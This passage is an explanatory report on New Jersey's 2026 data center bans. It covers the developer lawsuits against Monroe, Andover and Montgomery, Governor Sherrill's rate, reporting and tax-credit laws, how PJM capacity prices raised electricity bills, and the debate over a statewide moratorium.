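On April 8, the site's plan still allowed data centers. If Hexa's application was complete that day, or at any time through May 12, the board has to judge it by the old rules and the ban probably can't stop it. If a required document was still missing on May 13, the ban applies and Hexa would have to start again under it. The board announced its decision with one day left, which gave Hexa no realistic chance to supply anything missing.

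The missing document was a Certificate of Filing from the Pinelands Commission, which a developer gets by submitting its plans to the Commission. State rules bar a town in the Pinelands from treating an application as complete without one. Hexa had not obtained a new certificate for the data center and argues it didn't need one, given its earlier warehouse application. The answer depends on whether changing the use of one building counts as new development. A data center needs different power and cooling from a warehouse, so the township's position is plausible. According to McKillop, this point could affect seven of Hexa's 20 counts.

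Hexa's best evidence may be what Mayor Gregory Wolfe said on March 25, two weeks before Hexa applied. According to the complaint, Wolfe said officials would "deny any applications for that use" and block data centers "until we can get an ordinance in place." A completeness review is supposed to check whether the paperwork is there. Wolfe's remarks make it easier to argue that officials had already decided the outcome, but the remarks wouldn't help Hexa much if the certificate was necessary.

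Even if the application was complete, Monroe could argue that its ban falls under the exception for health and public safety. The ban mentions both, but most of its stated reasons concern the size of data centers and how well they fit their surroundings. A court would probably hesitate to accept that argument, because many zoning ordinances mention health and safety, and the exception could then cover so many of them that the rule would have little effect.

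### The clauses on earlier approvals and new applications

Two clauses in Monroe Township's *Ordinance O:25-2026* (2026) do more than ban a land use. Under the first, an earlier approval gives no right to a data center unless the center was already operating lawfully when the ban took effect. A town ordinance can't cancel protection that state law gives a developer, so this clause looks weak wherever a board has approved a data center. It matters less to Hexa, whose approval was for warehouses.

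The other clause makes it a violation to "apply for, obtain, or act under" any approval for a prohibited data center. Each day a violation continues past the deadline to correct it is a separate offense. But state law lets a property owner ask the zoning board for a use variance, so Monroe appears to be threatening people with penalties for using a legal procedure. Striking down either clause would not necessarily end the ban, because the ordinance provides that the rest survives if a court invalidates one part.

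The standards the council abandoned could also help Hexa. Monroe Township's *Draft Ordinance* (2026) would have required closed-loop cooling, a 500-foot rear setback and a limit of 50 dBA at neighboring homes from 8 p.m. to 7 a.m. Hexa said it was willing to meet these standards. McKillop thinks the township weakened its case by developing reasonable standards and then dropping them after public opposition.

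The township can answer that a council may consider a compromise and reject it. Until the state or federal government regulated data centers' power sources, this draft would have allowed only data centers that did not depend on the public grid. That would have steered Hexa toward a private power plant like Vineland's, which many of the ban's supporters would not have welcomed.

### Hexa's claims and the township's defense

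Hexa's complaint combines constitutional claims with ordinary zoning claims. The main ones are:

| Claim | Hexa's argument | The township's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Equal protection | Data centers resemble the warehouses and heavy water users that Monroe allows | Hexa has not identified a comparable project that Monroe treated better |
| Free speech | Data centers carry communications, so a ban burdens speech | The ban regulates buildings and not messages |
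| Contract | The ban interferes with Hexa's contractual rights | No existing contract promised Hexa a data center |
| State land-use law | The ban and the May 12 decision were arbitrary | A town may amend its zoning after public objections, and Hexa's application lacked the certificate |

Hexa also argues that Monroe violated New Jersey's "square corners" doctrine, which requires governments to deal fairly with private parties. In another count, Hexa alleges that the township did not give proper notice of the zoning change. That claim could be important because a court can strike down even a reasonable ordinance if the town adopted it improperly.

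The free-speech claim has attracted the most attention. Hexa argues in its complaint that "data centers are a medium of expression," according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *A South Jersey town banned data centers*. Hexa has some precedent for applying the First Amendment to zoning, since the US Supreme Court overturned a New Jersey borough's ban on live entertainment in *Schad v. Borough of Mount Ephraim* (1981). But unlike a live performance, which is itself expression, a data center mostly stores and processes what other people express. Monroe residents can also keep using data centers elsewhere.

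Ronald Chen, a constitutional scholar at Rutgers Law School, told Janoski that the claim was unlikely to succeed. If it did, he said, almost any utility that helps people communicate could claim the same protection, which "would make local government impossible." In November, the legal advocacy group Tech Justice Law (2026) filed a brief making a similar argument. EPIC, a privacy group that joined the brief, says the other signers include the Pinelands Alliance, which had distributed its own model ban.

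Hexa wants $300 million for the lost value of the project. It acquired about 170 acres in 2022 in a transfer worth $5 million, so the claim is 60 times the land price. Tech Justice Law points out that Hexa has no tenant, which makes the profits harder to prove. The land also keeps much of its value without a data center, because Monroe Township's *Ordinance O:20-2026* (2026) still allows warehouses there.

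New Jersey law generally protects towns from damages for passing an ordinance or refusing a permit. A developer that wins an ordinary zoning case usually gets a court order, such as one requiring the board to reconsider the application. Any damages for Hexa therefore depend mainly on its constitutional and civil rights claims, which look weaker than its arguments about the application. For example, the federal appeals court finds a due process violation in a land-use case only when the government's conduct "shocks the conscience," and policy reversals rarely meet that test. Hexa could plausibly win another hearing for its data center and still receive far less than $300 million, or nothing.

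### The move to federal court

Hexa sued in Gloucester County Superior Court. Monroe moved the case to federal court on July 6, which it could do because the complaint included federal claims. The case is now before Judge Edward Kiel in Camden.

On July 28, the township asked Kiel for permission to file a motion to dismiss. Hexa's lawyer, Jim Maley, opposed the request and asked Kiel to send most of the state-law claims back to Superior Court, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Monroe Township has requested the dismissal of a $300 million lawsuit* (2026). Maley wants a state judge to decide first whether Monroe broke the zoning laws, because a win there would strengthen Hexa's constitutional claims. The township wants Kiel to dismiss the federal claims first and then send the rest back to state court. Either way, a state judge would probably decide whether the application was complete.

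The case was still in federal court when Tech Justice Law filed its brief in November, and Hayes listed the case as active on December 2. There is no mention in the coverage of a decision on either side's request.

### Andover and Montgomery

National Land Developers, a Pennsylvania company, sued Andover on July 10 in Sussex County Superior Court. Its site on Stickles Pond Road is in an economic development zone that the township created in 2024, according to WRNJ Radio. The company argues that the ban violates the Municipal Land Use Law. The Township Journal reported that the complaint cites the township attorney's remark that only 16 days separated the ban's introduction from its planned adoption, while a land use board's review usually takes 30 to 45 days.

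The speed of the board's review is a weak argument by itself, because state law sets a maximum time for the review but no minimum. The complaint also calls the review "perfunctory" and argues that it contradicted the board's earlier findings on the ordinances that had allowed data centers. That argument is stronger, though a broadly worded master plan could be consistent with either allowing or banning data centers.

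Andover may not have to defend its ban. InsiderNJ's *A Rocky Date with Data in Andover* reports the township's lawyers' argument that National doesn't own the site and that its agreement to buy the property "evaporated" before it sued. The owner, BHT Properties of Florida, says it has nothing to do with the lawsuit and plans to build a warehouse. The township also says National never formally served it with the complaint. A federal judge in Tennessee recently dismissed a developer's challenge to a data center moratorium, partly because the company made inconsistent statements about its property interest, according to Law360's *Tenn. Judge Tosses Developer's Data Centers Moratorium Suit*. That decision doesn't bind New Jersey courts, but it shows how such a case can end without a ruling on the merits.

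The Superior Court scheduled a hearing on Andover's motion to dismiss for October 7. News coverage doesn't report the result. In December, Hayes, who had covered the Andover suit in August, wrote that "at least two" towns still faced lawsuits and named only Monroe and Montgomery. The Andover case may have ended by then, but "at least two" doesn't rule out a third town, and Hayes did not mention a dismissal.

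E. Kahn Development owns a former Johnson & Johnson site of about 300 acres in Montgomery. The township banned data centers on June 18, and Kahn sued in Superior Court on July 31, arguing that officials had no valid reason for the ban, according to The Montgomery News. Hayes reports that Kahn is seeking $300 million, the same amount as Hexa, and that its application for a data center was pending when the ban passed.

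Local coverage describes the application differently. *Developer Submits Industrial Plan for Kenvue Campus* (Preston, 2026) and *A New Jersey Town Draws a Line Against the AI Boom* (Preston, 2026), the latter published after the vote, both describe Kahn's pending plan as industrial, and neither calls it a data center. Kahn was also seeking support for housing on part of the site. But before the vote, the company's lawyer, Craig Gianetti, argued against the ban, telling officials that the site already had two 69,000-volt power lines and would suit a data center. Kahn may therefore have wanted to keep the option of building a data center without having applied for one. If so, the time-of-application rule would give the company little help.

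Kahn and the township have a longer-running dispute over what to build there, and Kahn may be suing partly to gain leverage. Kahn says it spent about $500,000 on a 417-home plan that officials had requested and later abandoned. On September 17, the township voted to study the site for redevelopment, which could lead to a settlement that has little to do with data centers. Hayes listed the suit as active in December.

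| Town | Ban adopted | Lawsuit filed | Days between | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monroe | April 22 | June 5 | 44 | Active in federal court, no reported ruling |
| Andover | May 28 | July 10 | 43 | Unclear after the October 7 hearing date |
| Montgomery | June 18 | July 31 | 43 | Active, no reported ruling |

New Jersey's court rules normally allow 45 days for this kind of challenge, so all three developers sued just before the deadline. The usual time to sue has now passed for any ban that a town adopted before late October. A court can extend the deadline in the public interest, and a developer could still raise constitutional objections if a town rejects its application.

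### The dispute in Mount Laurel

At the November 16 council meeting, nearly a dozen residents raised concerns about data centers, and Mayor Stephen Steglik dismissed other towns' bans. He argues that towns can't lawfully ban an industry and that a ban would bring a lawsuit.

The first part is wrong as a general statement of New Jersey law. In *Duffcon Concrete Products v. Borough of Cresskill* (1949), the state Supreme Court let a small residential borough exclude heavy industry, partly because other places in the region had suitable land. In South Jersey Media's *To be clear, data centers are banned here*, an official in another South Jersey township takes the opposite view from Steglik, arguing that towns can zone out data centers because the constitution doesn't protect them as a land use. Matthew Hale, a political scientist at Seton Hall University, also told Hayes that the bans were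 legally sound.

The best-known limit on what towns can exclude comes from a 1975 case against Mount Laurel itself, in which the state Supreme Court ruled that towns can't use zoning to keep out affordable housing. No comparable rule protects data centers. But *Duffcon* relied on industry having other places to locate, so the argument for any one ban could weaken as more towns pass bans.

Contributions to Steglik's campaign have made residents suspicious of his legal argument. The engineering firm Pennoni has supported him and his running mate, and has given at least $10,500 to other members of the all-Democratic council since 2024. Pennoni works on data centers in Virginia and advises a Pennsylvania town on zoning for them. Jessica Dunlap, who had asked for a ban at the meeting, said council members were "beholden to larger corporate interests."

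Residents have reason to ask about the contributions, but the contributions don't show that Pennoni influenced Steglik's position. Pennoni also donated to Governor Sherrill and State Senator Troy Singleton. Singleton said the firm's work goes well beyond data centers. Pennoni did not answer Hayes's questions about the donations. Steglik said that no developer had applied to build a data center in Mount Laurel.

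Steglik's prediction of a lawsuit has mostly not come true so far. Reporters have found three suits among the roughly 120 towns with bans or restrictions. Monroe's officials said the lawsuit there did "not come as a surprise," according to Baxtel, because they had warned at public meetings that a ban would lead to litigation.

Ben Dziobek replied to Steglik that developers have sued only over bans that came after a proposal, which is roughly true, but only if "proposal" is read loosely. Hexa formally applied for its data center on the day Monroe introduced the townwide ban. National had been interested in its site since 2022, but the coverage doesn't mention a formal application. Kahn's pending plan was apparently for something other than a data center. All three companies had a particular site and claimed to have lost something valuable. The owner of a large industrial property could still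 sue a town that has no data center application.

Dziobek's advice to act early is still sound, because an early ban applies to later applications and leaves fewer people with a reason to sue. But early bans may have gone unchallenged only because nobody has yet wanted to build in those towns badly enough to sue, so the lack of lawsuits doesn't prove that the bans are valid.

Beth McManus, the planner who warned towns against skipping the analysis, also told Hayes that a ban doesn't automatically expose a town to litigation, which puts her position between Steglik's and Dziobek's. The developers' criticism resembles her warning. Maley complained that nobody in Monroe had given "any scientific reasons" for its ban, and the other two plaintiffs also say their towns lacked a sound basis.

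Maley is also a commissioner in Collingswood, which banned data centers in August. He abstained from the vote, called the measure "a ban of reaction," and wanted to give the borough's planner six months to consider standards first. His client's lawsuit gives him an interest in making that argument, but McManus, who has advised towns across the state, offers similar advice.

Cherry Hill did more to prepare for a lawsuit before it voted on its ban. Its mayor, David Fleisher, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that he wasn't worried about being sued because the township had already put professional evidence on the record. If a developer does sue, the township can show a judge its planner's reasons for the ban.

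## What the state did instead of a statewide ban, January to December 2026

Rising electricity bills gave people a reason to oppose data centers even in parts of New Jersey that had none nearby. Mikie Sherrill campaigned for governor on energy costs, and on January 20, 2026, her first day in office, she ordered a freeze on utility rate increases. She refused to ban or pause data centers statewide. Over the summer she signed laws to make them pay more of their own costs and report their energy and water use, and to deny them new state tax credits. She left towns to decide whether to allow data centers.

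### How data centers raised electricity bills

Part of every electricity bill pays for capacity, which is a promise from power plant owners that their plants will be ready when demand is highest. PJM, the regional grid operator, buys capacity in advance through an auction. It forecasts peak demand for a future year, adds a safety margin and accepts the cheapest offers until it has enough. The last offer it accepts sets the price for all of them. New power plants take years to build, so a fairly small rise in expected demand can greatly raise the price of all the capacity PJM buys.

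The price rose to more than nine times its previous level in the July 2024 auction. It rose again in the next two auctions, in July and December 2025.

| Year of supply, from June | Price per MW per day | Total cost | Part due to data centers, according to the market monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024–25 | $28.92 | $2.2 billion | No estimate |
| 2025–26 | $269.92 | $14.7 billion | $9.3 billion (63%) |
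| 2026–27 | $329.17 | $16.1 billion | $7.3 billion (45%) |
| 2027–28 | $333.44 | $16.4 billion | $6.5 billion (40%) |

The estimates come from Monitoring Analytics, the independent company that monitors PJM's markets. It recalculated what PJM would have paid in each auction without data centers. Over the three years the difference was $23.1 billion, or 49% of the total. The share fell after the first year partly because a price cap held down the actual price. The calculation includes data centers that PJM expected but developers had not yet built, so customers were already paying higher prices because of some data centers that may never open.

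New Jersey's utilities buy power for most households at an auction each February. Suppliers include the cost of capacity in their bids, and the new rates start in June. The 2024 price jump therefore reached households on June 1, 2025, when typical bills rose by 17% to 20%, depending on the utility. For a home that draws 2.5 kilowatts when the grid is busiest, the extra capacity cost was roughly:

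$$0.0025 \text{ MW} \times (\$269.92 - \$28.92) \times 365 \text{ days} \approx \$220 \text{ a year}$$

That is about $18 a month. A 17% to 20% increase on a $150 monthly bill is about $26 to $30, so capacity costs would explain most of the increase. If data centers accounted for 63% of that year's capacity cost, they added about $13 a month to this bill, nearly half of the increase.

People disagree about how much data centers are to blame for the 20% increase. Racioppi (2026), in *New Jersey to put a series of 'guardrails' on data centers*, attributes it largely to them. Michele Siekerka, president of the New Jersey Business & Industry Association, said it was not clear that they were the main cause, according to the association's website. A Rutgers University report identified the aging grid as a bigger cause, according to The Local Girl's *NJ Assembly Approves Bill to Protect Utility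 Customers*. The Rutgers researchers also found little evidence from individual households, and planned to pay 200 households in New Jersey and Virginia to share their bills.

Judging by the monitor's figures, data centers were probably the largest single cause of the 2025 increase. Other causes included the closure of old power plants and a change in how PJM rates the reliability of gas plants. Sherrill often cited PJM's estimate that data centers drove 70% of new electricity demand in the previous year. That estimate measures growth in demand, so it doesn't mean that data centers caused 70% of anyone's bill.

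### The plan and the laws

Sherrill announced her data center plan at the State House on May 27. Under the plan, data centers would pay for their own energy, report what they used, provide well-paid construction jobs, and negotiate benefits for the towns where they were built. She signed the laws in two groups.

| Signed in 2026 | Bill | Main effect |
|---|---|---|
| July 7 | S731/A796 | Creates a separate electricity rate for large data centers |
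| July 7 | S1673/A2757 | Ends a bonus that utilities earned for belonging to PJM |
| July 7 | S4411/A5188 | Requires state approval for more power lines and substations |
| August 27 | S3379/A4096 | Requires data centers to report energy and water use every six months |
| August 27 | S4390/A5165 | Cancels $250 million in tax credits that the state had not yet awarded |

Two of the July laws concern utilities in general. One of them, S1673, requires New Jersey's utilities to belong to a grid operator like PJM. Federal rules let a utility earn an extra 0.5 percentage points of profit on its transmission investments only if it joins voluntarily, so New Jersey's utilities no longer qualify. Sherrill expected this to save customers up to $60 million a year, which is less than $1.40 a month for each of the state's 3.6 million residential customers.

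S4411 could matter more. It covers "supplemental" projects, which a utility plans for its own area and PJM does not require for regional grid reliability. According to the State of New Jersey, these projects cost the state's customers $14.7 billion from 2008 to 2025, or 79% of what they paid for transmission. New Jersey accounts for about 12% of PJM's demand but nearly 22% of its spending on such projects. The state must now review each project within 180 days, or 120 days if the project uses more advanced equipment. The lines PSE&G planned for Kenilworth are in this category, so the state will have to agree that similar future projects are necessary.

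Sherrill also announced a one-time $25 credit for every residential customer and another $150 for lower-income households. Her office said her actions over six months, including the three July laws, would save customers more than $1 billion a year, a figure from the consulting firm Synapse Energy Economics.

### How a separate rate protects other customers

Utilities usually spread network costs across all their customers, so other customers may have to keep paying for a substation after the data center it served closes. Assemblyman David Bailey Jr., who sponsored the bill and represents part of Cumberland County, compared it to a prenuptial agreement, according to WHYY's *N.J. General Assembly passes bill requiring large data centers to pay*.

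The final text, New Jersey Legislature's *Assembly, No. 796* (2026), leaves the details to the Board of Public Utilities (BPU), the state's energy regulator. The BPU will decide how large a data center must be for the new rate to apply, but it can't set the threshold above 50 MW. An earlier version set it at 100 MW. The BPU must also count data centers on neighboring sites as one if they share an owner, so a developer can't avoid the rate by dividing a campus into smaller buildings.

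The law has several protections for other customers:

- A data center must guarantee payment for at least 85% of the electricity it requests, normally for 10 years. If it asks for 100 MW and uses only 30, it still pays for 85.
- It must post a deposit or other security in case it closes early. If that isn't enough, the utility can recover the rest from other large data centers.
- It must tell the utility about similar requests it has made elsewhere. Developers often ask several utilities for power for a single project, which makes future demand look larger than it is.
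- In a grid emergency, the utility must cut power to large data centers before it cuts off homes, apart from uses that it has designated as critical.

These rules deal fairly well with the cost of wires and substations. Capacity is harder, because a data center can pay for its own capacity and still raise the price for everyone else. The law gives data centers a way to reduce demand elsewhere. For example, a data center could pay for batteries or more efficient air conditioners in people's homes and get credit for the power those homes no longer need at peak times. If each home saved 1 kilowatt, a 60 MW data center would have to pay for improvements in 60,000 homes to offset its demand. Those households would benefit directly, and PJM would have less capacity to buy.

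### Where the rate may fail

New Jersey can't control prices across the rest of PJM. A new data center in Virginia raises the price of capacity in New Jersey, whatever rate a data center in Kenilworth pays. When Sherrill signed the law, she admitted that it might have a limited effect on electric bills for this reason, SJ Climate News reported. She hoped other states would pass similar laws, and Virginia's regulators had already approved a new rate class for large users. The law also can't change federal control of wholesale prices and transmission rates.

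The BPU has until July 7, 2027 to write its standards, and utilities then have 180 days to propose their rates. That takes the process to about January 2028, and the BPU still has to approve the rates. By then, some of the data centers behind the current price increases will have been running for years.

A late amendment partly exempts projects that a utility had approved for service before the law took effect. They don't have to give the 85% guarantee, post the security or pay for the utility's studies, although most of the other rules still apply. The exemption covers only the amount of power the utility had already approved. If PSE&G had approved the first 60 MW or so for CoreWeave in Kenilworth, that part would be exempt, but an expansion to 250 MW would not.

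The wording on transmission is also somewhat ambiguous. One passage assigns data centers the cost of equipment that a utility builds "solely or primarily" for them. Another protects other customers from costs that result "entirely or nearly entirely" from data centers. A utility could describe a new line as partly for a data center and partly for a growing town, and the BPU would have to decide who pays.

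The law will probably have little effect on Vineland. The data center is supposed to make most of its own electricity, and the law normally doesn't apply to city-owned utilities like Vineland's. It could apply to DataOne if the company took power from Atlantic City Electric, because the BPU also has to write rules for data centers that combine on-site generation with a connection to the public grid.

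The law lets a data center meet its obligation to reduce demand in an emergency by running generators on its own site. That helps the grid, but people who live nearby could get more noise and exhaust.

Siekerka opposed the law for a different reason, calling it "a tariff on an emerging industry." Her objection has some merit if the new rate charges data centers more than it costs to serve them. But the law's main requirement is that other customers not subsidize data centers, which is a normal principle for setting utility rates.

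### Reporting, tax credits and advice for towns

S3379 requires data centers to report to the BPU on their total electricity use, how much of it goes to cooling and how much to computers, their highest daily water use, where the water comes from, and their on-site and backup power supplies. As introduced, the bill required reporting for three years and let the BPU make the requirement permanent, according to BillTrack50 (2026).

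Reports like these could have settled some of the arguments in Vineland, where estimates of annual water use ranged from 4.6 million to 20 million gallons. An honest report would also have revealed DataOne's 62 gas generators before the state fined the company for running them without permits. But the reports go to the BPU, which would have to share them with the DEP, the agency that issues air permits. Tittel points out that the law requires disclosure but sets no limits on water or energy use and doesn't restrict where anyone can build.

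S4390 ended the tax credit program that awarded CoreWeave $250 million, though the company keeps its award. *Legislature votes to eliminate $250 million in AI data center tax credits* (Seewald, 2026) reports that the Assembly passed the repeal 74 to 4 on June 30. An early version would have moved the remaining $250 million to battery storage and a $100 credit for lower-income electricity customers, but SJ Climate News reported that lawmakers later decided to cancel the money entirely. The repeal saves the state money on future projects but doesn't reduce electricity bills.

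For the last part of the plan, the state sent towns guidance on August 25 about community benefits agreements. In these contracts, a developer promises a town benefits such as money for schools, road repairs or the cleanup of neglected land. Such a contract could have made some of the promises at Vineland's town hall enforceable, including the vertical farm. The guidance arrived eight days after Vineland's planning board approved the second phase.

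The guidance is only advice to towns. A town has much less bargaining power if its zoning already allows data centers, because that power depends on being able to refuse the project. The guidance also describes the state's labor standards, including when developers must pay union-level wages. It can't require a private developer to use union labor, although Sherrill has said that her administration "made sure" data centers do.

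She made a similar overstatement about energy. The State of New Jersey announcement of August 27 describes the July law as requiring data centers to bring their own clean energy, but the law only directs the BPU to "incentivize" this. A data center can still buy ordinary grid power if it pays the full rate.

### The argument over a moratorium

The Pinelands Alliance wants New Jersey to stop approving large data centers for at least three years. Its *Data Center Victories* (2026) describes residents and advocacy groups playing "whack-a-mole" with one project after another, and argues that a pause would give communities time to understand the effects and plan for them. By late July, nearly 9,200 people had signed the Alliance's petition, according to NJ Spotlight News. ANJEC supports the same three-year pause.

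CRAN, the youth group behind many of the town bans, also campaigns for a statewide halt. Its founder, Ben Dziobek, dismissed the governor's laws as "one-off bills" that don't solve the whole problem. In May, more than 60 environmental, labor and community groups asked Sherrill to use her emergency powers to stop new data centers until the state had rules for them. When she signed the reporting law at a library in South Brunswick, dozens of people outside demanded a moratorium. Red Bank's council later banned data centers and became the first in the state to call for a statewide pause, according to Insider NJ's *Red Bank Bans Data Centers*.

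The New Jersey chapter of the Sierra Club took a different position, although it had criticized the Vineland project. *Sherrill rolls out NJ data center regulations* (Fazelpoor, 2026) reports that the chapter's director, Anjuli Ramos-Busot, stood beside Sherrill when she announced the plan. The chapter has written a model ordinance on where towns should allow data centers. Tittel, who used to run the chapter, accused environmental leaders who attended the August signing of giving Sherrill political cover. He counts at least 16 environmental moratoriums by 10 New Jersey governors over six decades, so a pause would not be unusual.

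Sherrill's main argument is that towns differ. "There are other towns where it probably makes sense," she told Politico in September (Kahn 2026, *Sherrill: ‘Towns can make their own decision’ on data centers*). She thought a town might reasonably accept a data center in an industrial park if the developer also paid for a community center. Her spokesperson, Darwin Pham, said she had acted "instead of doing a three-year study." She also wants New Jersey to attract AI companies, which a long moratorium would make harder.

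When the state leaves the decision to towns, a town that wants time to think usually has to adopt a permanent ban and risk a lawsuit, because state law makes a local moratorium so hard to pass. A state moratorium would give every town that time and protect towns that lack the money or expertise to negotiate with a company worth billions of dollars.

Sherrill has the better argument on electricity prices. Abe Silverman, the Johns Hopkins energy researcher, told Hayes that a moratorium makes a real difference in New York because that state has its own grid. New Jersey shares the PJM grid with other states, so data centers built in those states could still raise its prices under a statewide halt, as they could under the town bans. The case for a New Jersey moratorium is therefore strongest on noise, water, air pollution and land, but a pause on new approvals would not stop the projects in Vineland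 and Kenilworth.

Labor was divided. The head of IBEW Local 102, an electricians' union, joined Sherrill at the May announcement, while some labor groups signed the letter asking for a moratorium. Unions outside construction may have more reason to worry about AI's effect on their members' jobs. Business leaders opposed both the town bans and the separate rate, so Sherrill's plan satisfied neither the industry nor its strongest critics.

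Several other states considered a halt that year. Maine's legislature passed the first statewide moratorium on new data centers, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, ordered a one-year pause on new hyperscale data centers in July, and by December 2 a bill with stricter rules was on its way to her for signature, according to *New York Lawmakers Say the State’s Data Center Moratorium Doesn’t Go Far Enough* (Dalban, 2026).

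### What the polls found

Fairleigh Dickinson University released a poll on April 14 in which 65% of New Jersey voters favored banning new data center construction until new power plants were built. The question tied the ban to electricity supply and made it temporary, so it probably attracted people who would not support a permanent ban. In its headline, the university said voters would support anything to bring down prices, which suggests that many of them were thinking mainly about their bills.

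In a Stockton University poll of 642 registered voters, released on May 5, 56% favored a ban in their own town, with a margin of error of about 4 percentage points. Only 8% said data centers benefit their communities, and four in five were somewhat or very concerned about the effect on electricity costs. Opposition to data centers may partly reflect unease about AI itself, since almost three-quarters expected AI to take more jobs than it creates and 41% thought it would make their own lives worse.

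Support for some kind of ban was widespread. But both polls came out before Sherrill announced her plan, so they can't show whether voters still want a moratorium now that the state has rules.

### The race for Congress

Vineland's data center also became an issue in the election for New Jersey's 2nd Congressional District, held by the Republican Jeff Van Drew. Bayly Winder, the Democrat who organized the March rally in Vineland and called for a national moratorium, came third in the Democratic primary on June 2. With 93% of the vote counted, he had 9,319 votes, or about 22%, according to the Ocean City Sentinel. Zack Mullock, the mayor of Cape May, won with 16,819.

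Mullock then beat Van Drew on November 3. He led by nearly 5 points with 70% of the votes counted when Van Drew conceded (Hayes and Yi, 2026, *Republican Jeff Van Drew concedes NJ congressional seat in surprise victory*). Van Drew had won by 17 points two years earlier.

The data center may have cost Van Drew some votes in Cumberland County, but it probably explains little of such a large swing. In *Democratic blue wave washes away Van Drew in 2nd District*, Salant (2026) attributes the result to Democrats' strong showing across the country that night. The candidate who had campaigned hardest on the data center had already lost to another Democrat.

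### Bills still pending in December

New Jersey lawmakers had announced more than a dozen data center bills by September. At least four proposals could affect future projects. News coverage through early December doesn't report any of them becoming law.

**A5482** would pause data centers larger than 10 MW for six months, while the Pinelands Alliance wants a three-year pause. The BPU has a year to write standards for the new electricity rate, so the six-month pause could easily end before the standards were ready.

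**S4304** would ban secrecy agreements between data center developers and towns or landowners, and would bar towns from approving a project if the developer had made one. The Senate passed the bill in late October, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Senate passes bill to ban secrecy agreements in data center approvals* (2026), but it still needed the Assembly's approval. In June 2025, Vineland's planning board heard only that the tenant was a "European-based AI company." The bill would help in a case like that only if the name was left out because of a secrecy agreement.

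**S1857/A177** would stop towns from designating farmland as a redevelopment area, closing part of what the Pinelands Alliance calls the redevelopment loophole. The bill would have mattered most in Monroe, where Hexa Builders planned its project on farmland. It would probably not have prevented the Vineland project, because most of that site was a former sand mine.

**S4402** would steer large data centers toward industrial corridors and brownfields, which are former industrial sites that may be contaminated. The New Jersey Legislature's *NJ S4402* cites the need to protect drinking water, sensitive land and electricity customers. The bill would answer Tittel's complaint that the state has no plan for where data centers should go. But people in Vineland and Kenilworth objected to data centers on a former mine and an old pharmaceutical campus, which are close to the kinds of sites the bill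 describes.
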